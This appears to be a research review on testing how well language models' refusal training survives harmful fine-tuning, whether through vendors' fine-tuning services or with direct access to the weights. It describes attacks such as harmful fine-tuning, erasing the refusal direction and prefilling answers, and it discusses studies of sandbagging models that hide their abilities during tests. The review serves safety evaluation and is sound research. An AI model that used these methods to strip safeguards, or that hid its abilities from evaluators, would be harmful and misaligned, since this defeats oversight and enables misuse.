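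Neither defence had removed the harmful information. Training on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on biology text it was supposed to retain brought back most of its accuracy on the dangerous questions.

These experiments have limits. The TAR tests measured knowledge rather than willingness to answer, so they don't directly estimate how long refusals last. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion weights. In the RepNoise test, 75.3% of the questions had appeared in the training data, a flaw inherited from the original work. Qi, Wei and colleagues kept that data in their main tests so the results would be comparable.

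Other work confirms that RepNoise's results depend heavily on the random seed. In *Representation Noising*, a model trained with one seed withstood three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00008, while one trained with another seed failed after a single epoch at the same rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* gives RepNoise harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for three seeds under one attack. BECON, a newer defence, scored between 24.6 and 27.5 under the same attack, so RepNoise did better only with the first seed, which is the one used in the paper's main tables.

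Two 2026 papers continue the research on this weakness. *A Few Steps Further* examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* concludes that simple attacks can work against such defences in open-weight models.

### How a service could hide a fragile safeguard

Suppose a vendor protects a closed model with a method like TAR. Its fine-tuning service uses full fine-tuning for every job, with a 30-step warm-up and a constant learning rate. Customers can choose the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, as on OpenAI's service. An outside evaluator tries dozens of combinations and finds that the safeguard usually holds. The evaluator could reasonably call it durable, but someone with the weights could defeat it by lengthening the warm-up or switching to LoRA.

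The vendor might have chosen its settings simply because they work well for ordinary customers, but the evaluator would still have no way to find the weakness. A service that offers more settings gives the evaluator a better chance of finding it. Amazon, for example, lets customers change the number of warm-up steps for Nova.

Chance can hide a weakness in the same way. If an attack succeeds in a share *q* of runs, the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds is

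$$1-(1-q)^k$$

An attack that works 30% of the time would usually fail in a single test, but would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. On a fine-tuning service, each run costs money and gives the vendor another chance to notice the evaluator. Someone with the weights can repeat the attack privately, paying only for computing.

Fixed settings should therefore distort the results most for models with special defences. Ordinary refusal training can usually be removed with many different settings, so fixing them makes less difference. It can still matter, since Llama 3's refusal training withstood the settings that removed Llama 2's. An evaluator who compares an ordinary model with a defended one through the same service may greatly overestimate the defence.

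### Training methods that protect the model

A vendor can also choose a training method that protects refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes one that estimates during training how risky the data is and restricts the weight changes accordingly. In experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion weights, it preserved safety under both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, and the models still performed competitively on the tasks they were trained for. If a vendor used this method, a customer might see no loss of refusals.

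A fine-tuning service also leaves out every form of tampering that involves no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. An evaluator can try prompts on a hosted model but can't change its internal representations, so they can't test attacks such as erasing the refusal direction. If a model resists fine-tuning but not that attack, even a perfect search of the service's settings would make the weights seem more resistant to tampering than they are.

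### Safety examples added by the vendor

A vendor can mix its own safety examples into every customer's training data. Qi and colleagues imitated this on OpenAI's service by uploading training files for GPT-3.5 Turbo that also contained harmful requests paired with refusals. The middle row of the table covers the separate set of ten examples they had also used to compare the two routes.

| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
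|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 / 10 / 50 / 100 | 91.8% / 72.1% / 26.4% / 23.0% |
| Separate set of 10 examples | 0 / 3 / 5 / 10 | 87.3% / 43.3% / 40.0% / 13.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0 / 250 / 500 / 1,000 | 31.8% / 21.8% / 19.7% / 22.1% |

This is the clearest measurement of how much a single hidden restriction can change the result. If a vendor had silently added 100 safety examples to an evaluator's harmful data, the evaluator would have found a harmfulness rate of 23.0% instead of 91.8%. The first 50 safety examples cut the rate by 65 percentage points, and the next 50 cut it by only 3. With the Alpaca data, the rate rose slightly between 500 and 1,000 safety examples, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

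Safety examples never brought the rate back to its starting level, which was below 6% in all three cases. Fraser and colleagues suspected hidden safeguards when GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Safety examples could be one of those safeguards, but the 2023 results suggest that simply mixing them in would not have been enough to make the model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

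Only the vendor can tell the evaluator whether it adds such examples, and how many. Without that information, a low harmfulness rate has at least two possible explanations: the refusals may be durable, or the vendor may have retrained the model to refuse during the fine-tuning job.

### The safety test and filters in use

A safety test after training lowers the harmfulness rate a customer can obtain, but nobody outside the vendors can say by how much.

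The test may also affect an honest evaluator more than a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on their standard test but 63.3% under conditions the test did not cover. An evaluator who trains on openly harmful data without trying to conceal anything will probably have the model blocked. That result would be a poor guide to what an attacker could do through the same service or with the weights.

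Filters that check prompts and answers while people use the model add another layer. Suppose the fine-tuned model would answer a share *H* of harmful requests and a filter blocks a share *f* of those answers. The evaluator observes

$$H_{\text{observed}} = (1-f)\,H$$

An observed rate of 18% could come from a model that answers 90% of harmful requests behind a filter that blocks 80% of the answers, or from one that answers 20% behind a filter that blocks 10%. An evaluator who doesn't know *f* can't tell whether the model has lost nearly all its refusals, as in the first case, or kept most of them, as in the second. Qi, Wei and colleagues note that moderation and monitoring of this kind no longer apply once the weights are public.

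### Why no single correction factor works

Testers can't reliably estimate what direct training would do to a model by scaling up a result from a fine-tuning service. In the Gemini results, the correction needed differed even for one restriction and two models from the same company. Adding 50 points to correct for diluted data would have been about right for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but 30 to 40 points too much for 2.0 Flash.

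Even for a single model, the factor can vary with the fine-tuning data. Compared with using the largest number of safety examples tested, leaving them out multiplied GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by about 4.0 for the openly harmful data, 6.7 for the separate set of ten examples and 1.4 for Alpaca. Applying a factor from one kind of data to another could therefore produce a several-fold error.

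The restrictions also interact. If screening rejects a file, the number of safety examples the vendor would have added doesn't matter. If training has already removed nearly all the refusals, extra epochs can't raise the harmfulness rate much further. So the estimates for each restriction can't simply be added or multiplied unless someone has tested the restrictions in combination.

Small tests make even the individual estimates unreliable. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same configuration differed by 20 percentage points in their refusal rate after an attack. The test had only ten prompts, so this was a difference of two answers. At that size, an observed refusal rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%, which is wide enough to hide most of the effects described here.

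The table gives the direction in which each restriction moves the harmfulness rate, compared with the best attack on the weights.

| Restriction | Direction of bias | Evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Down for openly harmful data, little change for harmless data | Qi and colleagues: public tools flagged 4% to 27% in 2023. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*: 87% in 2026 | Vendors' actual detection rates, and what they do with a flag |
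| Data limits | Down | Murphy and colleagues: about 50 points for one Gemini model, 10 to 20 for another | Size for other models and for current services |
| Learning rate and epochs | Usually down, but extra epochs can also lower the rate | *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*: attack success rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 epochs | The vendor's underlying learning rate, and few studies vary it |
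| Training method | Down, probably most for models with special defences | Qi, Wei and colleagues: TAR's accuracy on dangerous questions rose from about 25% to above 60% in some attacks | Evidence comes from small open models, and the TAR tests measured knowledge |
| Added safety examples | Down | Qi and colleagues: 91.8% fell to 23.0% with 100 safety examples | Whether vendors add them, and how many |
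| Safety test after training | Down, perhaps more for an evaluator than for an attacker | Qi and colleagues: one model scored 4.2% on a standard test and 63.3% under other conditions | Pass thresholds, and the harmfulness of blocked models |
| Filters in use | Down | No direct measurement on a fine-tuning service | The share of harmful answers that the filters block |

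## What does a successful or failed attack through a fine-tuning service prove?

If an attack through a fine-tuning service succeeds, someone who holds the weights could remove the model's safety training with no more effort, provided that they can do what the vendor did. A failed attack shows much less, because the same model might lose its refusals within minutes once someone can train it freely. There is no correction factor for converting a result from the service into an estimate of the effort needed with the weights.

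### The bounding argument

Let 𝒫<sub>S</sub> be the set of procedures that the service permits and 𝒫<sub>W</sub> the set open to someone with the weights. If the second set contains everything in the first, at the same cost, then

$$\mathcal{P}_S \subseteq \mathcal{P}_W \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\mathcal{P}_W) \le R(\mathcal{P}_S) \le c$$

where *c* is the cost of any attack that succeeded through the service. The first inequality follows from the definition of removability as a least cost. The second holds because the successful attack is one of the permitted procedures, though perhaps not the cheapest.

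Zhan and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's refusals through OpenAI's service with 340 examples. Someone with that version's weights would therefore need at most 340 to do the same, and the testers could know this without seeing the weights. The minimum might be ten, or zero if erasing the refusal direction worked.

A failed attack gives no value for *c*. It rules out one procedure under one set of conditions, but others might still work. Even if a tester could show that no permitted procedure works, so that *R*(𝒫<sub>S</sub>) is infinite, the inequality would give no finite upper bound on *R*(𝒫<sub>W</sub>).

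The guarantee applies to the whole set of attacks available at each level of access, so a single attack on the weights can still do worse than one that needs less access. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained by various methods to suppress dangerous biology knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. It did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on only 60. Someone with the weights can also write prompts, so they could still do at least as well on the other five models as someone without the weights, but a tester who tried only fine-tuning would have missed the stronger prompt attack.

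The success must also count as removal. FAR.AI's test of GPT-3.5 sets no useful limit, because the model rarely refused even before training.

### When the holder of the weights can't repeat the attack

The argument assumes that the holder of the weights can copy the vendor's procedure for the same price. If copying it costs an extra amount *K*, the limit becomes

$$R(\mathcal{P}_W) \le c + K$$

For a small model, *K* is close to zero. For a very large one, such as the 405-billion-weight Llama model that FAR.AI could fine-tune only in compressed form, the hardware alone could cost far more than *c*. A limit expressed as a number of examples is therefore safer than one expressed in money, although it too depends on the holder being able to match the vendor's training method.

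The vendor's method may be hard to copy. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with the reinforcement-learning software it uses to train its own reasoning models, and Wallace and colleagues published only a general description, so someone who downloaded the weights could not repeat that run from the paper. The researchers also note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

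For refusals, this matters little, because public methods such as erasing the refusal direction can remove them without any of the company's software. The premise is much weaker if the test also measures how far training can raise a model's dangerous capabilities, because the result then depends more on the quality of the data and the training software.

The limit also applies only to the version the tester attacked, which is often older or smaller than the deployed model. Even a developer testing its own model can face this problem. Wallace and colleagues evaluated a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable with those for the released model.

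### Explaining a failed attack

If a model still refuses harmful requests after an attack through a fine-tuning service, durable safety training is only one of at least five possible reasons. Each reason requires a different follow-up test.

| Possible reason | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The refusals are durable | Attack the weights, or have the vendor do so, with more training and several methods | These attacks fail too, but work on an ordinary model |
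| The vendor removed some of the data | Give the target answers a harmless habit, such as a fixed closing phrase | The habit appears after training on harmless examples but not after training on harmful ones |
| The settings were too weak | Use the same settings on a model with fragile refusals, then double the training | The fragile model also keeps refusing, or harmfulness is still rising |
| A filter outside the model blocked the answers | Ask the vendor to turn the filter off or list the replies it blocked | Harmful answers appear without the filter |
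| The tester lacked skill or time | Have a second team try, or give the first team a model with a known weakness | The second team succeeds, or the first team misses the known weakness |

*A Few Steps Further* recommends testing for weak attack settings by attacking an undefended model in the same way as the defended one. Its experiments show how much this comparison can change the conclusion. The researchers built six defences into each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and trained every model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 updates. They repeated this at three learning rates and measured harmfulness at 21 points during training.

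All 72 runs on defended models left the model more harmful than before. StrongREJECT scores, which range from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average and by as little as 0.022. With Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one reached 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by then. A tester who stopped early, or who had no undefended model for comparison, could have reported that some of the defences worked.

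One defence, VAA, did keep one model's harmfulness score low throughout the attack. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, and the score of the model, Zephyr, stayed at or below 0.069. This is better evidence of durability than any failed attack through a service, because the attackers controlled the training. But VAA had cut Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, so part of the resistance may come from that damage. Each run also used a single random seed, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the defence would survive a longer attack.

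Training for longer can make an attack less successful. When the researchers attacked a Qwen model defended with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost much of its capability. A customer of OpenAI's service, which keeps only the last three checkpoints, might never see the peak. *A Few Steps Further* cites a 2019 guide to testing defences, led by Nicholas Carlini, which recommends plotting the attack's success against the amount of effort and checking that doubling the effort doesn't increase success.

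Filters and monitoring can interfere with the test. Partway through the Canadian study of GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI emailed Fraser and colleagues to say it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The cause was almost certainly ten questions in the safety benchmark about promoting political beliefs. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they finished some of the comparisons without those questions, using 430 instead of 440.

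Their results also offer some evidence about why GPT-4o-mini's refusals survived. The fine-tuned model answered fewer harmful requests, but some of its answers to requests for hate speech were more toxic than anything the original model wrote, including a threat to kill the user for voting. The training was evidently strong enough to change the model's behaviour, which makes it more likely that added safety training or a filter preserved the refusals. The results don't show which, and the toxicity test covered only five of the benchmark's 44 categories.

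Even a thorough search of fine-tuning settings leaves other attacks untried. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested models with defences against harmful fine-tuning, using two attacks that involve no training: erasing the refusal direction, and writing the opening of the model's answer for it. The share of successful attacks rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The lower end of that range suggests that some defences still had an effect. But a customer of a fine-tuning service couldn't erase the refusal direction.

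A failed attack supports only a narrow claim about the attacks that the tester tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this with the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover an hour with better equipment. A tester could similarly report that a model's refusals survived 12 fine-tuning jobs of up to 500 examples each through a named service in a given month. That would be accurate, and useful to a customer worried about misuse of the same service.

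### How much one failure should change a tester's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's refusals are durable, meaning that they can withstand attacks of the size being tried. If they are durable, the test reports a failed attack 95% of the time. The other 5% covers mistakes, such as a judge that scores harmless answers as harmful. Let *f* be the chance that an attack fails even though the refusals are fragile. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the refusals are durable as

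$$P(\text{durable}\mid\text{failure}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + f \times 0.90}$$

The service's screening and fixed settings often stop attacks on fragile models, so suppose *f* is 60% for attacks through the service and 5% for attacks with direct access to the weights.

| | Through the service | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack on fragile refusals fails | 60% | 5% |
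| Probability of durable refusals before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After one failed attack | 15% | 68% |
| After one successful attack | 1.4% | 0.6% |

A failed attack through the fine-tuning service barely changes the estimate of how durable the model's refusals are, because such attacks often fail even when the refusals are fragile. If the same attack fails with direct access to the weights, that is strong evidence of durability, since fragile refusals would rarely survive it. A successful attack is informative by either route.

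The starting estimate matters a lot when the evidence is weak. Someone who started at 50% would move to 61% after the failed attack through the service, and might think their conclusion came from the test when it came mostly from their prior belief. If the failed attack had changed the weights directly, they would move to 95%.

Repeating a failed attack through the same service usually adds little evidence, because the attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If each attempt were independent, five failures in a row would raise the probability from 10% to about 53%. But suppose the 60% chance of failure has two sources: a 50% chance that the vendor's restrictions block every attack on the model and, if they don't, a 20% chance that each attack fails by bad luck. Five failures then leave the probability at about 15%, where it stood after the first. The repeats have ruled out bad luck but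 not the restrictions, so a sixth job wouldn't help. The tester would learn more from one attempt that removes the shared cause, such as a job that the vendor runs without screening.

### How much a safety score moves by chance

Real tests produce a score rather than the clear-cut success or failure in the example so far. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two small open models and showed that this score can shift a good deal after changes that most researchers would consider trivial.

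First, they asked each model the same questions five times, with the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words) set to 0.7. The scores varied between repeats, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another, so a tester who asked only once could have recorded either response.

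Temperature also affected the Llama models, which were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. Llama's ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a tester with only one fine-tuned copy might have found the opposite.

The random seed for training had the most striking effect, moving the Llama model's score between 0.73 and 0.82. If the tester had decided in advance that a score of 0.80 counts as removal, the same attack would have succeeded with some seeds and failed with others.

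These results allow a rough estimate of how many runs a comparison needs. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and the tester does *k* runs in each of two conditions, a difference in averages has to exceed about

$$1.96\, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A range of nine points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. The threshold is then about 11 points with one run in each condition and about 5 points with five. This uses the most variable case in the study, and five runs give only a crude estimate of *s*, so other models may need fewer runs. Still, a single job through a service and a single run on the weights can reveal only a large gap.

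Repeating a training run costs more on a service. One GPT-4o-mini job cost the Canadian team $37.95 on the larger of the two datasets and $17.42 on the other, so they repeated the training with different seeds only on the cheaper one. The scores of the resulting models also varied widely, so this variation is not confined to small open models. The cost gives testers on a service a reason to do too few runs to notice it.

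How to combine the runs depends on the question. Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish between average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who weaken a safeguard by accident, and worst-case security, which concerns anyone trying to remove it. An organisation that plans to fine-tune a model should look at the average and the spread across runs. An attacker needs only one successful run, so the relevant result for worst-case security is the most harmful model that is still capable. The tester should first question that model again to check that its score wasn't a fluke.

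### Trying the method on a model with a known weakness

In the worked example, the conclusion depended on *f*, the chance that an attack fails against fragile refusals. A tester can estimate *f* by attacking models whose refusals are known to be fragile. Researchers who study hidden capabilities have developed a similar check, and their results show how a reasonable method can fail.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, the model imitates a much weaker one. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. Because they could enter the password at any time and see the model's full ability, they knew how much of it each method had missed. A simple score for a method is

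$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

Here the *A*s are the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, when locked, and with the password. A score of 1 means the method recovered everything, and 0 means it recovered nothing.

Fine-tuning on good example answers usually came close to 1. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example often recovered most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

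Training on a weaker model's answers often left performance far below the full level, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in some tasks but did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A tester who had tried only reinforcement learning might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

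Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well investigators and their methods could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify those two without knowing how the first team had trained them. The second team spent 160 person-hours using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, and classified one model correctly. It was confident that only one of the five was fit to deploy, but that model was a sandbagger.

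With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question exposed the sandbagger the team had earlier trusted. But the team's estimate of the probability that the other sandbagger was hiding something fell from 93% to 49%, turning a correct verdict into a wrong one. That model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time to train any model on those. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed it, so the evidence was missing because of the team's schedule rather than how well the model hid its ability.

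Later analysis also showed that one correct demonstration of the tested task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Training against refusals or on tasks where the model wasn't underperforming did not. The demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Passwords are an imperfect stand-in for refusals, and both teams warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for other reasons. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. They didn't consider developers who deliberately make a model resist fine-tuning. So a method that fails on a locked model is probably too weak to trust, but one that succeeds could still fail on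 a harder case.

The obvious practice model for a removal test is an open one with ordinary refusal training, which the tester can attack both directly and through a simulated service. If all of 20 direct attacks succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that *f* is below about 14%. If *f* were 14%, one failed attack on the real target would raise the probability of durable refusals from 10% to 43%. Showing with the same confidence that *f* is no higher than the 5% in the worked example would take 59 runs without a failure. At the price *Badllama 3* gives for an 8-billion-weight model, the computing for those 59 runs would cost less than $30.

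The runs should cover several models, because a method that works every time on one model can fail on another. For example, the settings used for Llama 2 failed on Llama 3.

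## Do tests on the weights overstate the risk of a model served only through an API?

Many of the most capable models are available only through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send prompts to a model running on the vendor's computers. A test on the weights usually overstates what those customers can obtain from the model today, sometimes by a wide margin. The test is still worth running because weights can leave the vendor's control, and testers who search for dangerous prompts can miss ones that an attacker later finds.

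### The objection from realism

Customers of a hosted model can't alter its weights unless the vendor sells fine-tuning, and OpenAI is about to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model, meaning the trained network, from a system, which adds an interface, safety filters and a particular use. An attack on the weights tests only the model, so it leaves out the filters that customers would also have to get past.

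The vendor of a hosted model can also respond to misuse. It can check who its customers are, monitor what they do, enforce a usage policy, and patch or withdraw the model (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download more than 3 million times a month.

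A weight-level test could lead a vendor to reject a defence that would work on its own service. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, which trains a model before release to resist harmful fine-tuning, against a strong attack and a weak one. The weak attack ran for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, roughly what a customer might manage through a service with good screening. Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after this attack was 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with a version of Booster tuned against attacks of this kind. Under the strong attack, the defended model still reached at least 0.82.

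An organisation choosing between two hosted models would also learn very little from weight-level tests, because almost every model fails them and the scores are close together. In the same benchmark, the most damaging attack raised all 21 models' scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and early tests of a 32-billion-weight and a 70-billion-weight model gave 0.88 and 0.93.

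The UK AI Security Institute already tests vendors' protections separately from models' abilities. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, based on tests of those measures. On this view, evaluators should test a hosted model by trying to get harmful answers from the same service that customers use.

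### When the weights leave the vendor

Outsiders may later be able to alter a model's weights even if they can't today. A thief could copy the weights, an employee could leak them, or the vendor could release them or install a copy on a customer's own computers. Che and colleagues give leaks as one reason for testing models by altering their weights, citing a 2024 RAND report on weight theft. Anthropic evidently thought states might steal weights, since it expected, in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that a model able to automate or greatly speed up AI research would need protection against such theft.

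Vendors also change what customers can do with a model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions the opening of a fine-tuning API among the developments that matter for testing. Casper and colleagues describe such an API as a possible intermediate step before a developer releases a model's weights, so a closed model could later become open.

A small chance of a leak can matter a great deal. Let ℓ be the probability that the weights get out, and let the two *H*s be the harmfulness rates available through the service and with the weights. The expected rate is

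$$\bar{H} = (1-\ell)\,H_{\text{service}} + \ell\,H_{\text{weights}}$$

Suppose the rate is 2% through the service and 90% with the weights, and the probability of a leak, ℓ, is 5%. The expected rate is then 6.4%, and about 70% of it comes from the possible leak. Reporting 90% as the hosted model's risk would overstate the expected rate by a factor of 14. These numbers are invented, and real harm also depends on who obtains the weights. A group capable of stealing the weights from a major AI company could probably also afford the few dollars that removing refusals tends to cost, so against that group the vendor has to rely on its security rather than on refusal training.

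### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues also make an argument that applies even if the weights never leave the vendor. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect, and testers could likewise attack a model more severely than its customers can. This margin is useful because nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token strings is

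$$100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the known universe. The worst answer that a tester finds is therefore only a lower limit on the worst answer the model could give.

Prompt tests can also miss risks in other ways. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that swapping one ordinary system prompt for another can substantially change how often the same attack works on the same model. Some automated searches for harmful prompts follow gradients, which estimate how each change to the prompt would affect the answer. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training that suppresses a model's knowledge by distorting its activations can make those gradients uninformative. The search could then fail even though a harmful prompt exists.

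The comparison with buildings is imperfect because an engineer who loads a floor with five times the expected weight is applying more of the same stress, while fine-tuning is a different kind of attack from a prompt. A fine-tuning test helps predict how well a model resists prompt attacks only if models that are weak against one tend to be weak against the other, or if fine-tuning reliably does more damage. Che and colleagues tested both possibilities.

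### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of the biology covered by WMDP. Several scramble the model's activations on text about the subject, and one trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know it. The researchers saved eight versions from each method's training run and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

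Five of the attacks used prompts. Two used gradients to search for prompts, one used another kind of automated search, one had a language model write them, and one used a prompt written by a person. The other six attacks changed the model itself. Two disturbed its activations, and one pruned it by deleting the 15% of weights that seemed least important. The other three fine-tuned it. Two of these used LoRA, one on Wikipedia text and one on biology papers, and the third used full fine-tuning on biology papers. Every attack had to work across the whole set of questions, not just one.

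The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's private attack on 60. Nearly all the models are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so they provide weaker evidence than 65 separately trained models would. Still, the researchers who trained the models could not prepare for the Institute's attack because they had not seen it.

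Fine-tuning also took much less computation. By the researchers' count, it took 1 to 16 forward passes through the model, each with a backward pass to compute the updates, while one of the gradient searches took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes.

For each method, the table shows the version that best combined a large loss of dangerous knowledge with little other damage. Random guessing scores 25% on the biology questions. MT-Bench measures the quality of longer answers, and the researchers put its scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

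| Method | Biology score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
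| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

These results support both the objection and the reply. Excluding TAR, prompts raised the biology score by 1 to 14 points, while attacks on the weights or activations raised it by 31 to 47. The latter brought most models close to the original Llama's 70%, so they mainly revealed knowledge that was in the model before it was suppressed. Using them to estimate what a customer could extract with prompts would have been safe but far too pessimistic, unless much better prompts exist.

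The two kinds of test can also rank methods differently. RMU held up better than circuit breaking when attackers could change the model, but worse against prompts. A vendor that never lets customers change the weights would have chosen the wrong method if it had looked only at the first result.

Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning can reliably undo the best suppression methods within 16 steps. That figure doesn't cover every attack they ran, since their appendix lists runs of up to 50 steps. But their main point doesn't depend on the longer runs, because a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

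TAR was the only method that resisted, and the model it produced was barely usable. Its MT-Bench score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12 before any attack, and it struggled to write fluent text. Damage alone probably doesn't explain the resistance, since the gradient-difference model was just as damaged and still recovered to 67%. A longer attack might have overcome TAR. When Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model for 1,000 steps, its accuracy on these questions rose above 60%.

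### What fine-tuning on harmless data resembles

Che and colleagues also examined whether different attacks succeeded on the same models. Attacks of similar design usually did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was an exception, because it tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks that don't use gradients, rather than the same models as fine-tuning on biology papers. Pruning also tended to succeed where those prompt attacks did. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks, and the strongest separated the biology fine-tuning from the other attacks.

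Severe changes to a model, such as fine-tuning on biology papers, therefore give a cautious limit, while milder ones, such as pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, help to predict which models are vulnerable to prompts. Both milder attacks still correlated with the success of the Institute's private attack, when most other correlations had weakened. Adding attacks that change the model to a prediction based on prompt attacks improved estimates of the worst prompt attack's success, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks. It didn't consistently improve estimates of the average prompt attack's success.

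This grouping suggests that a customer of a fine-tuning service that accepts only harmless data is closer to someone writing prompts than to someone holding the weights. Che and colleagues did not test such a service, and they tried only one harmless dataset with one group of settings. Hossain and colleagues found a similar gap for refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

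Harmless data can be related or unrelated to the hazardous subject, though. Half of the settings that Che and colleagues classed as adversarial used biology papers with no hazardous content, including the run that took a single step. The subject of the data therefore seems to matter as well as its harmfulness, and a service that checks only for harmful content might still allow the stronger kind of attack. Similarly, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that its method for suppressing knowledge, K-FADE, resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than two older methods did, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on documents about related subjects.

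In other experiments, even training on unrelated data brought suppressed knowledge back. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous abilities of an RMU model with as few as ten unrelated examples. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used several methods to suppress a set of facts in a small Llama model, then trained it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca. The facts came back under most of the methods. The protection provided by a rule that allows only harmless training data therefore depends on how the developer suppressed the knowledge.

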